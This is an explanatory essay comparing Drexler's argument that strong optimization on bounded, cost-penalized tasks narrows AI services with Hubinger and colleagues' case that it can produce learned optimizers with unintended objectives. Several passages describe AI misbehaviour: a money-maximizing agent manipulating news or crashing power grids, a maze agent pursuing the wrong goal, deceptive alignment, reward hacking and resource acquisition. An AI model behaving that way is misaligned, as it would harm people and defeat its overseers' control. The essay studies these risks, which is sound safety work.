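# Does strong optimization on a bounded task constrain an AI service or make it more general?

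## Services, bounded tasks and optimization pressure

An AI service is an AI system that performs a task, such as machine translation, for a client within limits of time and resources. AI safety researchers disagree about what happens when developers strongly optimize such a system for its task. In the Future of Humanity Institute report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that strong optimization removes whatever the task does not need, making the service narrower and safer. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described how the search for a good system might instead produce one that runs its own search, toward an objective its developers did not choose. Many terms, especially "optimize", appear in both works but do not always have the same meaning.

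### Training as search

To build a modern AI system, programmers choose a family of candidate systems, a way of scoring them, and an algorithm that searches the family for one that scores well, rather than writing out the system's behavior rule by rule. The candidates differ only in the values of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, an explainer on the website Cold Takes, illustrates this with linear regression. The data might be pairs of temperatures and ice cream sales, the candidates are all the straight lines y = ax + b, and the parameters are a and b.

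Suppose a kiosk sold 40 ice creams on a day of 20 degrees, 50 at 25 degrees and 60 at 30. Each line, sales = a × temperature + b, is scored by the sum of its three squared errors. The line with a = 1 and b = 20 gets the first day right but misses the second by 5 and the third by 10, so it scores 125. The line with a = 2 and b = 0 scores zero, and the search ends there because no line can score lower.

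Training a neural network is the same kind of search on a larger scale. A Google translation model that Drexler describes had 278 million parameters where the line has two. Nobody can try every setting of so many numbers, so developers mostly use gradient descent: an algorithm works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the error, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimize

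E over x ~ D of loss(f_θ, x)

Here f_θ is the system with parameters θ, and "loss" measures how badly the system does on input x. The average loss is the *training objective*. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and collects rewards, the objective is usually the expected total reward, which training is meant to increase. Optimization is strong when the search gets close to the best attainable score.

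The D in the formula is the *training distribution*, the range of inputs or situations on which developers train and score the system. The formula does not cover inputs outside D. For example, the kiosk's line fits perfectly between 20 and 30 degrees, but at minus 10 degrees it predicts sales of minus 20 ice creams.

The two camps agree that once training ends, a system computes its outputs from its parameters alone. Hubinger and colleagues point out that its actions no longer depend on the objective that shaped it. Drexler likewise treats each released version as a fixed piece of software that can exercise a skill without learning anything further, although he grants that developers can also build systems that learn as they act.

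### Services and bounded tasks

The client of a service may be a person or another program. A self-driving car contains services for perception and planning that no passenger ever deals with. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which shares its title with the report, Drexler (2018) described services as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The definition concerns what a system delivers and leaves open how it works inside. A service can therefore also be an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts toward goals, and Drexler counts autonomous cars as both. The definition excludes systems whose actions serve no client, which he thinks are better described in terms of goals than services.

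A task is bounded when its objective is limited in space, time and scope, so that remote or later effects don't change the score. In translation, for example, the system receives a sentence, produces a sentence in another language, and the episode ends. Formally, the translator is a function from one string of characters to another. Its score doesn't depend on what the reader later does with the translation, and a translator that somehow arranged for easier sentences to arrive next week would not raise its score on today's sentence.

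For contrast, Drexler describes a reinforcement learning system with full internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. Almost any event in the world can affect that objective. The system could take a short position, a bet that some price will fall, and then raise the position's value by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

Developers rarely write down a task's boundary. They build translation systems, for example, without a formal specification of "translate this". As Drexler notes, the scope of the task is implicit in the training data, the objective function, the limits on resources and the measures of efficiency. Boundedness therefore describes how developers score a system, and the dispute is over whether the trained system has matching limits.

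### What optimization might constrain

Optimization can "constrain" a service by limiting its capabilities, its behavior, or its goals. Its capabilities include everything it could do on some input, even one it will never receive. Its behavior is what it does with the inputs it receives. Its goal, if it has one, is the outcome it chooses its outputs to bring about.

A system can have broad capabilities and narrow aims, and translation is again the clearest example. Some knowledge of chemistry helps a system translate chemistry textbooks, and some knowledge of human motives helps it translate novels. Drexler therefore expects the best translation systems to have very broad knowledge of the world. But such a system would output only translations, and its aims, if it had any, would not extend beyond the text it was given.

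Some evidence for the breadth was already available when Drexler wrote. Google had trained a single network, scored only on translation, to handle 12 language pairs with no more parameters than its model for one pair. Researchers found that the network's intermediate encodings placed sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever the language, and well apart from sentences with other meanings. Drexler interprets this as a representation of meaning that is largely independent of any particular language. The finding concerns what the network can represent and leaves open whether it pursues anything.

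Arguments about whether optimization constrains an AI service often use evidence about its capabilities to draw conclusions about its aims, or evidence about its behavior to draw conclusions about its capabilities. If a translation system can also answer questions about chemistry, optimization did not confine its capabilities to translation, but this does not establish anything about its aims. A record of staying on task is weak evidence about capabilities, because a system that has only been asked to translate will have such a record whatever else it can do.

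The 2019 report claims that broad knowledge is compatible with a bounded task, and also that an efficient translator will lack competencies far from its task, such as guiding a vehicle. Holding both claims requires separating knowing about a subject from being able to act in it. That separation is plausible for steering a car, but much less obvious for skills exercised in text, such as giving advice or drawing up a plan, where the knowledge is close to the skill. In a more recent essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) describes systems that carry out tasks within scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". Such scopes limit what a system may do and the resources it can use, but not how broad its abilities are.

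### Narrow objectives and narrow distributions

"Narrow training" is ambiguous too. It can mean a narrow objective (a simple score) or a narrow task distribution (a small range of situations where the system has to earn that score).

A general translation system has a simple measure of success but a wide range of inputs. Its developers can reduce its performance to one number, such as the closeness of its output to a human translation, but the sentences it must translate come from all kinds of text, including contracts, sermons, sports pages and molecular biology papers. Google trained its system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. To score well across such varied text, a network has to handle much of what people write about. A translator built only for weather bulletins could use exactly the same score and need only a few hundred words and a handful of sentence patterns. The difference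 in what the two systems must learn comes entirely from the distribution of their inputs. Conversely, a controller for one machine in one factory might have an elaborate score that weighs speed, wear, energy use and safety, yet face the same few situations every day.

So a simple objective does not by itself show that the system will be simple. The simplicity of a score also has little to do with whether the task is bounded. The internet money-maker has a very simple score, the balance in an account, but its task sets no limit on where or when its effects may count toward that score.

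Training on a narrow distribution may help limit an AI service's capabilities, but it can also leave open which aim the service learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn identical rewards, and further optimization on those mazes will not favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent goes to a door, while the second goes just as skillfully to a red object. Training on mazes with doors of many colors would have distinguished the two agents.

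### Being optimized and optimizing

Unlike the maze agent, many products of optimization do not pursue anything. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle well because a human designer searched through possible objects for one that would. The cap itself does not search through alternatives, and it has no representation of water or bottles. Holding water is the purpose it was optimized for, but the cap does not optimize for anything.

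Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented in the system. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through parameter settings. So does a planning program. An ordinary image classifier generally does not, because it maps pictures to labels without such a search, even though training optimized it to make few errors. But a neural network could also come to run a planning procedure, predicting the results of several courses of action and choosing the one it scores highest. There would then be two optimizers, the training algorithm and the network it produced. Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and call the objective it uses to score options the mesa-objective. The plainer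 terms are *learned optimizer* and *learned objective*. A learned optimizer is the trained network itself, not a second agent hidden within it.

On this definition, whether a system optimizes depends on how it works internally, and its outputs may not reveal it. One translation system might produce each sentence directly from a large store of learned associations. Another might draft several versions, score them by some internal standard and output the best. The two could return the same text for every sentence in the training data. Every system's behavior also fits some goal, as a bottle cap's fits the goal of behaving like a bottle cap, so finding a goal that fits doesn't show that the system optimizes.

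Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the definition. They assume that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. A system might steadily pursue something without any search that an inspector could identify. Even so, the distinction locates the disagreement fairly precisely. Drexler uses "strong optimization" to mean pressure that developers apply from outside, as the designer did to the cap. His critics accept that developers can apply such pressure, but ask whether enough of it, on a hard enough task, produces a system that, unlike the cap, is itself an optimizer.

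### From the 2015 memo to language models

The idea that optimization could restrain an AI system predates Drexler's January 2019 report. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a memo that grew out of a December 2014 talk, Drexler (2015) proposed compressing a powerful learning system to its smallest workable form and then teaching copies of it separate specialties. Developers could restrict each specialist further by optimizing its trade-off between resources and performance on a stream of tasks from its own field, which would limit its scope for other functions. He added that the extent of this shaping would sometimes be hard to judge. Between December 2016 and November 2018 Drexler circulated the texts that became the 2019 report, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2.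 The paper by Hubinger and colleagues followed in June 2019, and its acknowledgments thank Drexler for feedback on earlier versions. By 2023 large language models had changed the examples people relied on. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) objected that the report had neglected foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses, and had left the impression that each task would get a model trained from scratch. A month later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas a single general technology now provided translation, summaries, medical answers and computer code. He still thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well, because developers go on to specialize these general models with further training and prompts. He called the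 resulting task focus "flawed, but bounded".

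## Drexler's case that strong optimization constrains a service

In Section 8 of the 2019 report, Drexler argues that the harder developers optimize a system for a bounded task, with an objective that also counts costs, the less it can do outside that task and the fewer side effects it has. Researchers who study AI risk have often assumed the opposite, that more "optimization power" gives a system a wider range of abilities and so makes it more dangerous. Drexler replies that they usually have in mind open-ended objectives and few limits on resources, as with the system that maximizes the money in a bank account.

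### The premises

Drexler starts with the limits on the objective. A bounded task gives no reward for remote or later effects, so training does not favor systems that produce them. This bears on instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that agents with very different final goals would often benefit from the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent. Drexler accepts this for goals that concern the future. But a system whose whole goal is to translate one sentence would waste effort by acquiring resources that arrive after the sentence is finished.

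A narrow task does not by itself ensure that strong optimization constrains a service. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky noted that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. The task is narrow, but "best possible" sets no limit on time or equipment. Drexler therefore wants the objective to include the cost of resources. If developers score a chess program on its play minus the cost of its computing, a program that fills the planet with chess hardware would score very badly.

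Drexler also wants the objective to penalize effects outside the task. Suppose a delivery robot's score depends only on parcels delivered and electricity used. Trampling a flower bed on the way would not change the score. If the score also penalizes damage that people care about, further optimization reduces that damage. Developers would need to measure which effects matter to people, and Drexler suggests training models to predict human approval from the enormous written record of people judging one another's actions.

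The last premise is that abilities outside the task use resources, because they take parameters to store and computation to run. If the objective penalizes resource use, a system without an unused ability scores higher than an otherwise identical system with it, and a strong enough search will find the system without it. Drexler concludes that optimizing for such an objective excludes abilities outside the task.

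Drexler compares AI services to vehicles. A competitive race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. Optimizing the race car for speed was enough to rule out passengers, because extra seats and a taller body would have added weight and drag. A less thoroughly optimized car might have had room for a family. In the same way, Drexler writes, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, and an efficient path planner will never provide translations.

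The comparison is imperfect. A car body cannot be both low and tall, so racing and carrying passengers conflict directly. A translator could contain a route planner and still translate every sentence just as well, though it would be larger and perhaps slower. So for software, the argument depends heavily on how much weight the objective gives to size and speed. Drexler treats that weight as a choice for developers, who can set it above the actual cost of computing in order to shape the system.

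If the argument works, developers don't need to foresee what could go wrong, which is an advantage over most safety measures. A list of forbidden actions, for example, covers only the actions its writers imagined. A common worry about powerful systems is that they will achieve their stated goals through unexpected plans with harmful side effects. Making such a plan requires modeling parts of the world outside the task and searching through unusual actions. A system that can't do this can't form the plan, even if nobody thought to prohibit it.

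Drexler extends the argument to AI systems that build other AI systems, where fears of runaway improvement are strongest. Designing a translator on a given set of machines by a given date is a bounded task, and so is designing the system that designs the translator. He traces errors in earlier discussions to the assumption that better performance means looser constraints on behavior. For bounded tasks, he calls this assumption "exactly wrong". He adds, as a joke, that the optimized components of an AI development system will have no spare time to think about taking over the world.

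### Which components survive

Drexler gives the argument in words, but a formula makes its conditions easier to check. Suppose developers search for the system that maximizes

task score − λ × compute − μ × side effects

Here λ is the number of points that one unit of computing costs, and μ is the number of points that one unit of side effects costs. Now take a single component and compare the system with and without it, leaving everything else unchanged. Writing Δ for the difference the component makes, it survives strong optimization only if

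Δscore > λ × Δcompute + μ × Δside effects

An invented example is a translation service with quality measured from 0 to 100 and with λ and μ both set to 0.5. One possible component is a planner for driving routes. Another is a general reasoning module that works out what pronouns refer to, follows an argument across paragraphs and notices when a literal translation would make a text contradict itself. A third emails writers to ask what they meant by ambiguous sentences, which improves the translations but bothers a lot of people.

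| Component | Points added | Compute added | Side effects added | Total cost in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Dropped |
| General reasoning module | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4 | Kept |
| Emails to authors | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | Dropped |

The result depends on both penalty terms. If μ were zero, the emails would add 3 points and incur a penalty of 1, so the service would send them. If λ were zero, a translator would score the same with or without the route planner, so optimization would not remove the planner. Drexler considers both penalties natural for AI services, partly because competing providers have to deliver results quickly and cheaply, but this does not settle whether training itself includes them.

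The general reasoning module stays because it improves translation, even though it could also help with many other tasks. Developers could remove it by raising λ above 0.75, but translation quality would then fall by 6 points. Past a certain point, a higher penalty on computing narrows the service only by making it worse at translation.

Drexler's wording allows for this. In Section 9.4 he grants that a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, but says these "will not be both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". That excludes the route planner in the example, which carries a 2-point penalty and contributes nothing. It does not exclude an ability that carries a large penalty but is needed for the task, or an irrelevant ability that carries almost no penalty, perhaps because it comes with a component the task already requires. If the reasoning module can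 also work out driving routes, there is no separate route planner to remove. The inequality therefore supports the claim that an efficient translator will never plan a vehicle's path only if planning the path takes machinery or information that translation does not.

### Missing information and outside tools

Information can supply that missing condition. Drexler argues in Section 9.3 that a system's outputs won't contain information it never receives in training or in use. A system can infer some things it isn't given, but there are limits. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. A translator that never receives a map, a position or an image of the road lacks the information to guide a car through a particular city, however well it reasons.

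This limit applies at any level of intelligence and doesn't depend on λ. It also applies to groups of systems, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever code the components use to communicate. Drexler admits that the limits of a system's competence may not be sharp. He is confident only that a system will lack abilities far from its task, such as proving theorems in a system built for vision.

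The argument from missing information is much weaker for a system trained on text about everything. For such a system, Drexler relies on the form of the task. His translator, for example, knows a great deal but outputs only translations. In Section 21 he calls this task focus a robust and natural consequence of optimizing for a specific task. He expects the same of many other tasks, but says how many is an open question. Unlike the constraint in Section 8, this one may leave the system with very broad abilities.

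Developers can also move abilities out of a system by giving it tools. Drexler argues that under suitable optimization pressure, a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will not develop an equivalent. Suppose the translation service can call a separate reasoning service, which supplies 5 of the 6 points for 2 units of computing. The internal module would then add only the remaining point and use 4 units of computing, so optimization would remove it. The translation service still benefits from general reasoning, but developers can test the reasoning service separately, limit access to it and see when the translation service calls it.

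Drexler thinks such records of calls could also work as an alarm. A system that organizes food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using services for synthesizing neurotoxins, that would be a reason to investigate. Some component in this arrangement still has to do general reasoning. That is consistent with Drexler's wider picture, in which a collection of services can do everything although no single service does.

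### Distilling a general learner

In his 2015 memo, Drexler proposed selecting for small size even in generally intelligent systems. He assumed that AI systems can already improve AI systems, that nobody understands their contents, that commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway, and that the problem of controlling superintelligent agents remains unsolved. An improvement process takes an AI system and a measure of success and returns a rewritten system. Drexler would ask for the smallest version that still passes a set of tests, rather than the most intelligent version, which would be the obvious choice. The tests examine how well a system learns after suitable teaching. The "MDL" in the memo's title stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can specify something.

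Vocabulary would be among the first things lost, because it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. The compressed learner could not work out by general reasoning whether the people outside speak English or Chicomuceltec. The same applies to most of history and biology, which are largely made up of facts that could have been different. Mathematics, logic and general methods of learning would remain, at least implicitly.

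Drexler expected compression to remove plans as well. A specific plan for acting in the outside world has to contain facts about that world, and a system that only needs the ability to learn has no use for them. He considered the objection that a hostile system might hide its plans inside structures that the tests require. He answered that the compression process could build new, compact structures that do the same job and throw the old ones away without understanding them. This answer assumes that the compressing system is not itself hostile. In case it is, he suggested going back to a version saved before any problem appeared and adding compression steps along the way.

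After developers had trained copies of the learner in separate specialties, a second round of compression could remove a specialist's ability to learn more. Restarting the specialist from the same saved state for each task would keep it from accumulating information.

As in the keep-or-drop inequality, compression in this procedure removes what the tests do not require. In the first round, the tests require general learning ability, so compression removes facts and keeps the most general part of the system. A narrow specialist appears only later, after developers have switched to narrow teaching and narrow tests. The tests therefore determine whether pressure toward small size removes what makes a system general.

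Drexler wrote in the memo that the techniques could not ensure safety by themselves, because someone could combine specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. He also noted, in discussing AI systems for engineering, that means-ends analysis (working out which steps would lead to a goal) forms a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning. So a specialist that is extremely good at designing circuits might contain procedures quite similar to a strategist's.

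### What Drexler does not claim

Section 8's argument applies only to bounded objectives that include costs, and Drexler repeatedly warns that people may not limit themselves to such objectives. In Section 14 he says that people may deliberately build adaptive agents that pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, and that these present "particularly difficult problems". In Section 18 he warns that developers could remove the separation between a training system and the agent it produces. He also writes that having methods of control available does not prevent accidents or abuse.

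Drexler also doesn't claim that safe components always make a safe whole. Services that work together could develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended, and he sees no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents that would make this easy to rule out. He calls for research on how to design stable, transparent systems and on what systems prone to such behavior would look like. He thinks developers should still study models of unified agents, because these models can help identify dangerous arrangements of services.

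A service can also do harm by succeeding at its task. Drexler's example is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to form supportive emotional relationships with people while making conversations as long as possible. Optimization that removes everything irrelevant to holding people's attention still leaves a system that does this very well, even if each conversation is bounded and developers also optimize for low computing costs. A penalty for unwanted effects would help only if developers recognized this effect as unwanted and measured it.

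The argument also does not establish what a surviving planner would pursue. In Section 8, Drexler deals with perverse plans mainly by removing the resources for making them. If a task requires general planning, those resources stay, and safety has to come from the planner's goals or from limits on what it can do. Rewards in reinforcement learning guide the training algorithm as it adjusts the system, and Drexler argues separately in Section 18 that it is a mistake to assume the trained system values them. This counters the idea that every such system seeks reward, but it does not by itself show which goals, if any, a particular system has learned.

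### The argument after language models

When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he still saw the pressure that Section 8 describes, and said that language models were, in an evolutionary sense, "trying" to become smaller and more efficient, other things being equal. But he now put more weight on a pressure in the other direction. As models become more capable, people want to use them more, so more copies run, consume more resources and have more effects on the world, including unintended ones. He added that Darwinian competition brings out agent-like tendencies over evolutionary time, and that AI evolution can be fast.

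The two pressures can operate together because one acts on the computing used per answer and the other on the number of answers. If a model comes to need a tenth of the computing per answer and people therefore use it fifty times as much, total computing rises fivefold. A term in the model's objective that penalizes computing can reduce the amount each answer uses without limiting the total.

In the review, Drexler also conceded that the breadth of language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his claim that a general agent would be more complex than a collection of services. He thought general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than he had believed. Although he described language models as intelligent without having goals, he noted that they could readily play an AI system planning world conquest if prompted. Optimization had not removed that ability, which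 is very different from summarizing documents or answering medical questions.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a June 2025 essay in his Substack newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler acknowledges that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models could become, then makes a new economic case for specialized models. Training cost grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of training text, and the best amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, so a model ten times larger costs about a hundred times as much to train. By this arithmetic, the budget for training one model with 500 billion parameters could instead pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The smaller models would also produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar.

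Drexler explains that specialized models had not already taken over because computing was not the main expense. Somebody has to decide where specialization makes sense, collect the data, judge the results and coordinate the models, and people who know cardiology rarely know machine learning. Training one model on everything was often easier and turned out to be unexpectedly powerful. In terms of the inequality, specialization requires work that a count of computing leaves out. Drexler expects AI assistance to reduce that work.

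He also expects large general models to remain as coordinators that understand a request and pass its parts to specialists. Generality would then be one specialty among others. He notes the drawback that a model specializing in coordination could direct enormous AI resources with minimal capabilities of its own. Outside tools may keep a component small, but they can also greatly increase what it can do.

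In his November 2025 essay on whether AI systems want anything, Drexler turns from capabilities to goals. Biological evolution selects whole organisms for survival, which is why animals have a drive to preserve themselves. AI development selects parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, and designs that learn efficiently. The system's survival is not part of the training objective, so Drexler does not expect a survival drive to underlie everything else the system does. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing.

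Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave as if they had goals, or even try to preserve themselves. He calls this "contingent agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that results from particular conditions and design choices. One source is training data, since language models learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive and gain power, and the right context can activate those patterns. The other sources he lists are reinforcement learning in interactive environments, designs that maintain persistent goals, and economic pressure on companies and their AI systems. He thinks developers can address such risks through training, design and governance, whereas an inherent drive would be harder to counter.

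Drexler stresses that in reinforcement learning the goal comes from outside the system, through the reward function. Training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or to want to play at all. This is a good reason not to assume that a system rewarded for winning a game will want to play endlessly. It is a weaker reason to expect that training won't produce an unintended objective, as it did in the maze agent that heads for red things instead of doors.

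Drexler's main worry in that essay is that selection for pleasing people could produce systems that give people what they appear to want while eroding their judgment and their control over their own lives. He compares this to social media algorithms, which cause harm by successfully maximizing engagement.

The following winter, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* collected two years of the newsletter's essays. Drexler still holds that completing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective, and that optimizing for it means using fewer resources. He says "real risks" remain, including reward hacking (earning a high score in ways the developers did not intend) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while concealing different aims). He regards both as engineering and governance problems rather than inevitable consequences of high capability.

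The essay's safety proposals depend much less on removing abilities from each system. Several models propose competing plans, other models criticize them, people choose among them with AI advice, and specialized systems carry out pieces of the chosen plan with limited authority and budgets. Drexler wants each system to be as capable as possible, and he argues that the whole can be trustworthy even if some components are not. A translation system that turned out to be able to plan a vehicle's path would be less of a concern here, because nobody would have given it control of a vehicle.

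## The case that optimization selects for general machinery

By Drexler's own reasoning, strong optimization keeps a general component if its contribution to the task score outweighs the resources it uses. Hubinger and colleagues argue in Section 2 of their 2019 paper that on many difficult tasks, a general component is the least resource-intensive way to reach a high score. If so, developers who push harder for performance on one task may get a system with planning or problem-solving procedures that would also work on other tasks.

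The argument does not cover every task. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training a tic-tac-toe player need not produce a planner. By contrast, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi in 2019 combined learned judgments about positions with a hand-written search through possible moves and replies. Hubinger and colleagues think a network that learned to play chess well without this built-in search would plausibly have to develop something like it internally.

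### Optimization power in bits

Both training and a trained system can do the work of finding a good action, and Hubinger and colleagues measure that work in bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It depends on how unlikely a random choice is to do at least as well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. A random choice would do at least that well two times in eight, or one in four, and since 4 is 2 × 2, the optimization power is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the number of outcomes that count as good enough.

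Suppose a controller has 1,024 possible policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each circumstance. If 16 of them perform well enough, something has to narrow the 1,024 down to those 16, which takes 6 bits. If only one performs well enough, it takes 10 bits. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits.

Training can supply those bits by selecting a system whose reactions are already right, or the trained system can supply them by comparing options each time it acts. Many systems of 2019 used far more computing in training than in operation, which favors doing the work in training. That produces a network of finely tuned heuristics, or rules of thumb, that does no searching. But heuristics fixed in training have to work in every situation the system will meet, whereas a search at run time only has to find a good action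 for the current one.

### How variety favors search

Hubinger and colleagues turn this contrast into a toy model. Suppose the training distribution contains N situations, and each requires a completely different policy. Training applies P bits of optimization in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It uses f(x) of those bits to build an internal search that can supply x bits in any situation, and the remaining P − f(x) to tune the system's responses directly. Tuning for one situation is useless in the others, so each situation gets only 1/N of it. The search runs afresh in every situation, so each one gets the full x. If training finds the best mixture, the amount of search will be

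x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no larger than P

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets largest. Increasing x by one small step adds that step to the total. It also uses up bits that could have gone into tuning, at a rate of f′(x), the slope of f, and this loss is spread over N situations. More search is therefore worthwhile until f′(x) = N, or until there are no bits left to spend.

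The paper leaves f open. As an example, suppose f(x) = x² and P = 100, so that each extra bit of search uses more of the 100 bits than the last. The slope of f is then 2x, and the best amount of search is N/2. It can't exceed 10, because a 10-bit search uses all 100 bits.

| Situations (N) | Bits from internal search | Bits from tuning | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
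| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two situations, internal search contributes 1 of the 50.5 bits, and leaving it out would lower the total by only half a bit. The service is almost entirely tuned responses, much as Drexler would expect. With 20 situations, internal search supplies all 10 bits, double the 5 available without it, so the best system is a problem solver with no responses tuned to particular situations.

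Variety matters more here than the strength of the optimization. With N fixed at 20, raising P from 25 to 100 raises the best amount of search from 5 bits to 10. Raising P again, to 400, leaves search at 10 of 25 bits, with the rest going to tuning. The formula does not include whether the task is bounded. Translating a sentence is a bounded task, but the sentences vary enormously. The toy model therefore supports Drexler only for services that meet few kinds of situation, not for bounded tasks that cover many.

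Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect with biological evolution. In plants, selection acted directly on responses and was spread over a very wide range of conditions, so those responses are simple. Animals with nervous systems work out part of their behavior on the spot, and humans can do this even in surroundings their ancestors never encountered.

The assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy favors search. Grammar learned from one sentence helps with the next, so a million sentences count as far fewer than a million separate situations. If one policy worked for all of them, N would effectively be 1. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, because one can divide the same environment into situations at several levels of detail. They also assume that building a search takes the same effort however varied the environment is, because search procedures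 look much alike everywhere, and concede that this is only roughly true.

With f(x) = x², the first small amount of search takes almost no bits, which may be unrealistic. Gradient descent improves a system in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues note that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before any of it helps. Suppose that having any search at all takes 20 bits on top of the x². With eight situations, the best system with search then reaches 12 bits, while a system without it reaches 12.5. Search does better only with nine or more situations. The toy model also leaves out the computing that a search uses each time it runs, and Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that a penalty on running time would make learned optimizers less likely.

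*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that keeping training tasks highly restricted might make learned optimizers less likely. This is close to Drexler's advice, and the paper cites his report for the idea that many separate AI services could together match a single general system while remaining competitive. This approach would work best where developers can divide the work into tasks with little variety, which is easier for the controller of a factory machine than for a translator.

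They also argue that a service that deals with people may need machinery for predicting what someone with a certain goal would do. A system could reuse that machinery to choose its own outputs. This could happen even if the task never mentions people, because a model of human thinking may help a system predict any data that humans produced, such as the novels and contracts used to train a translator.

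### A solver for a single maze

Hubinger and colleagues give another argument, which applies even when training does not cover many situations. A system receives a maze as input and must output a path from start to finish, but training uses only one very long maze. The system could store the path turn by turn, or it could store a general procedure for finding paths through mazes and run it on the input. If training favors short programs strongly enough, it may select the general procedure, which is shorter. The resulting system can solve every maze, even though its developers needed it to solve only one.

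Storing the path through a hypothetical maze with 10,000 left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that explores the maze and remembers where it has been might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character. If the path had only 20 turns, storing it would take 20 bits, far fewer than the program. Compression therefore favors general machinery when the answers are long and a short procedure can generate them. It doesn't favor general machinery in a classifier trained on random noise, because no short procedure can generate the answers.

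In this example, Drexler's pressure toward small size leads to the opposite of his conclusion. In his 2015 memo, a narrow specialist appeared once developers switched to narrow tests. The test here is about as narrow as a test can be, but the smallest system that passes it is a general maze solver. In the keep-or-drop inequality, the solver's ability on other mazes adds nothing to its size, because removing that ability would mean storing the path, which would make the system larger.

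Real training exerts some pressure toward simplicity. Developers may penalize large parameter values or make different parts of a network share parameters. A network's limited size also favors solutions that perform well with few parameters. Hubinger and colleagues also cite research showing that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without an explicit penalty.

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, objects that this is the wrong kind of simplicity, because a program's length does not reflect how long it takes to run. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order, which would take far too long for all but very short lists. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarce. Deep learning instead fixes the amount of computation in advance. Vendrov describes it as a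 search for the parameters that give the best approximate answer using, say, 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. An internal search would use some of that computation and memory, and a large collection of heuristics might make better use of them. Vendrov also thinks that penalties on large parameters do little to favor short descriptions, because a network with small parameters can still take a very long description.

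This is a serious problem for the maze argument as a prediction about neural networks. A network with millions of parameters can easily store 10,000 turns, and gradient descent may produce stored turns much more readily than a maze solver. Hubinger and colleagues consider learned optimizers more plausible for a hypothetical search for the shortest program than for realistic training. Vendrov grants that networks might learn internal search for tasks with few regularities to exploit, and gives the example of an agent that meets randomly generated mazes, which is again a case with a large N.

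The objection applies only to search, which is one kind of general machinery. A network could handle almost any maze well by recognizing dead ends and promising corridors, without comparing complete paths. It would not be a learned optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it could still handle far more than the one maze its task required. If Vendrov is right, strong optimization might produce general capabilities more readily than it produces internal planners.

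### General-purpose search

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that search can use constraints to exclude nearly all possible plans without considering them one by one. He says critics instead picture a needlessly wasteful system that generates complete plans and then throws out the bad ones. People planning a trip to the grocery store rarely do this. Someone with a full calendar looks for a free hour first, because time is the tightest constraint, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they choose an hour after which they can go straight home.

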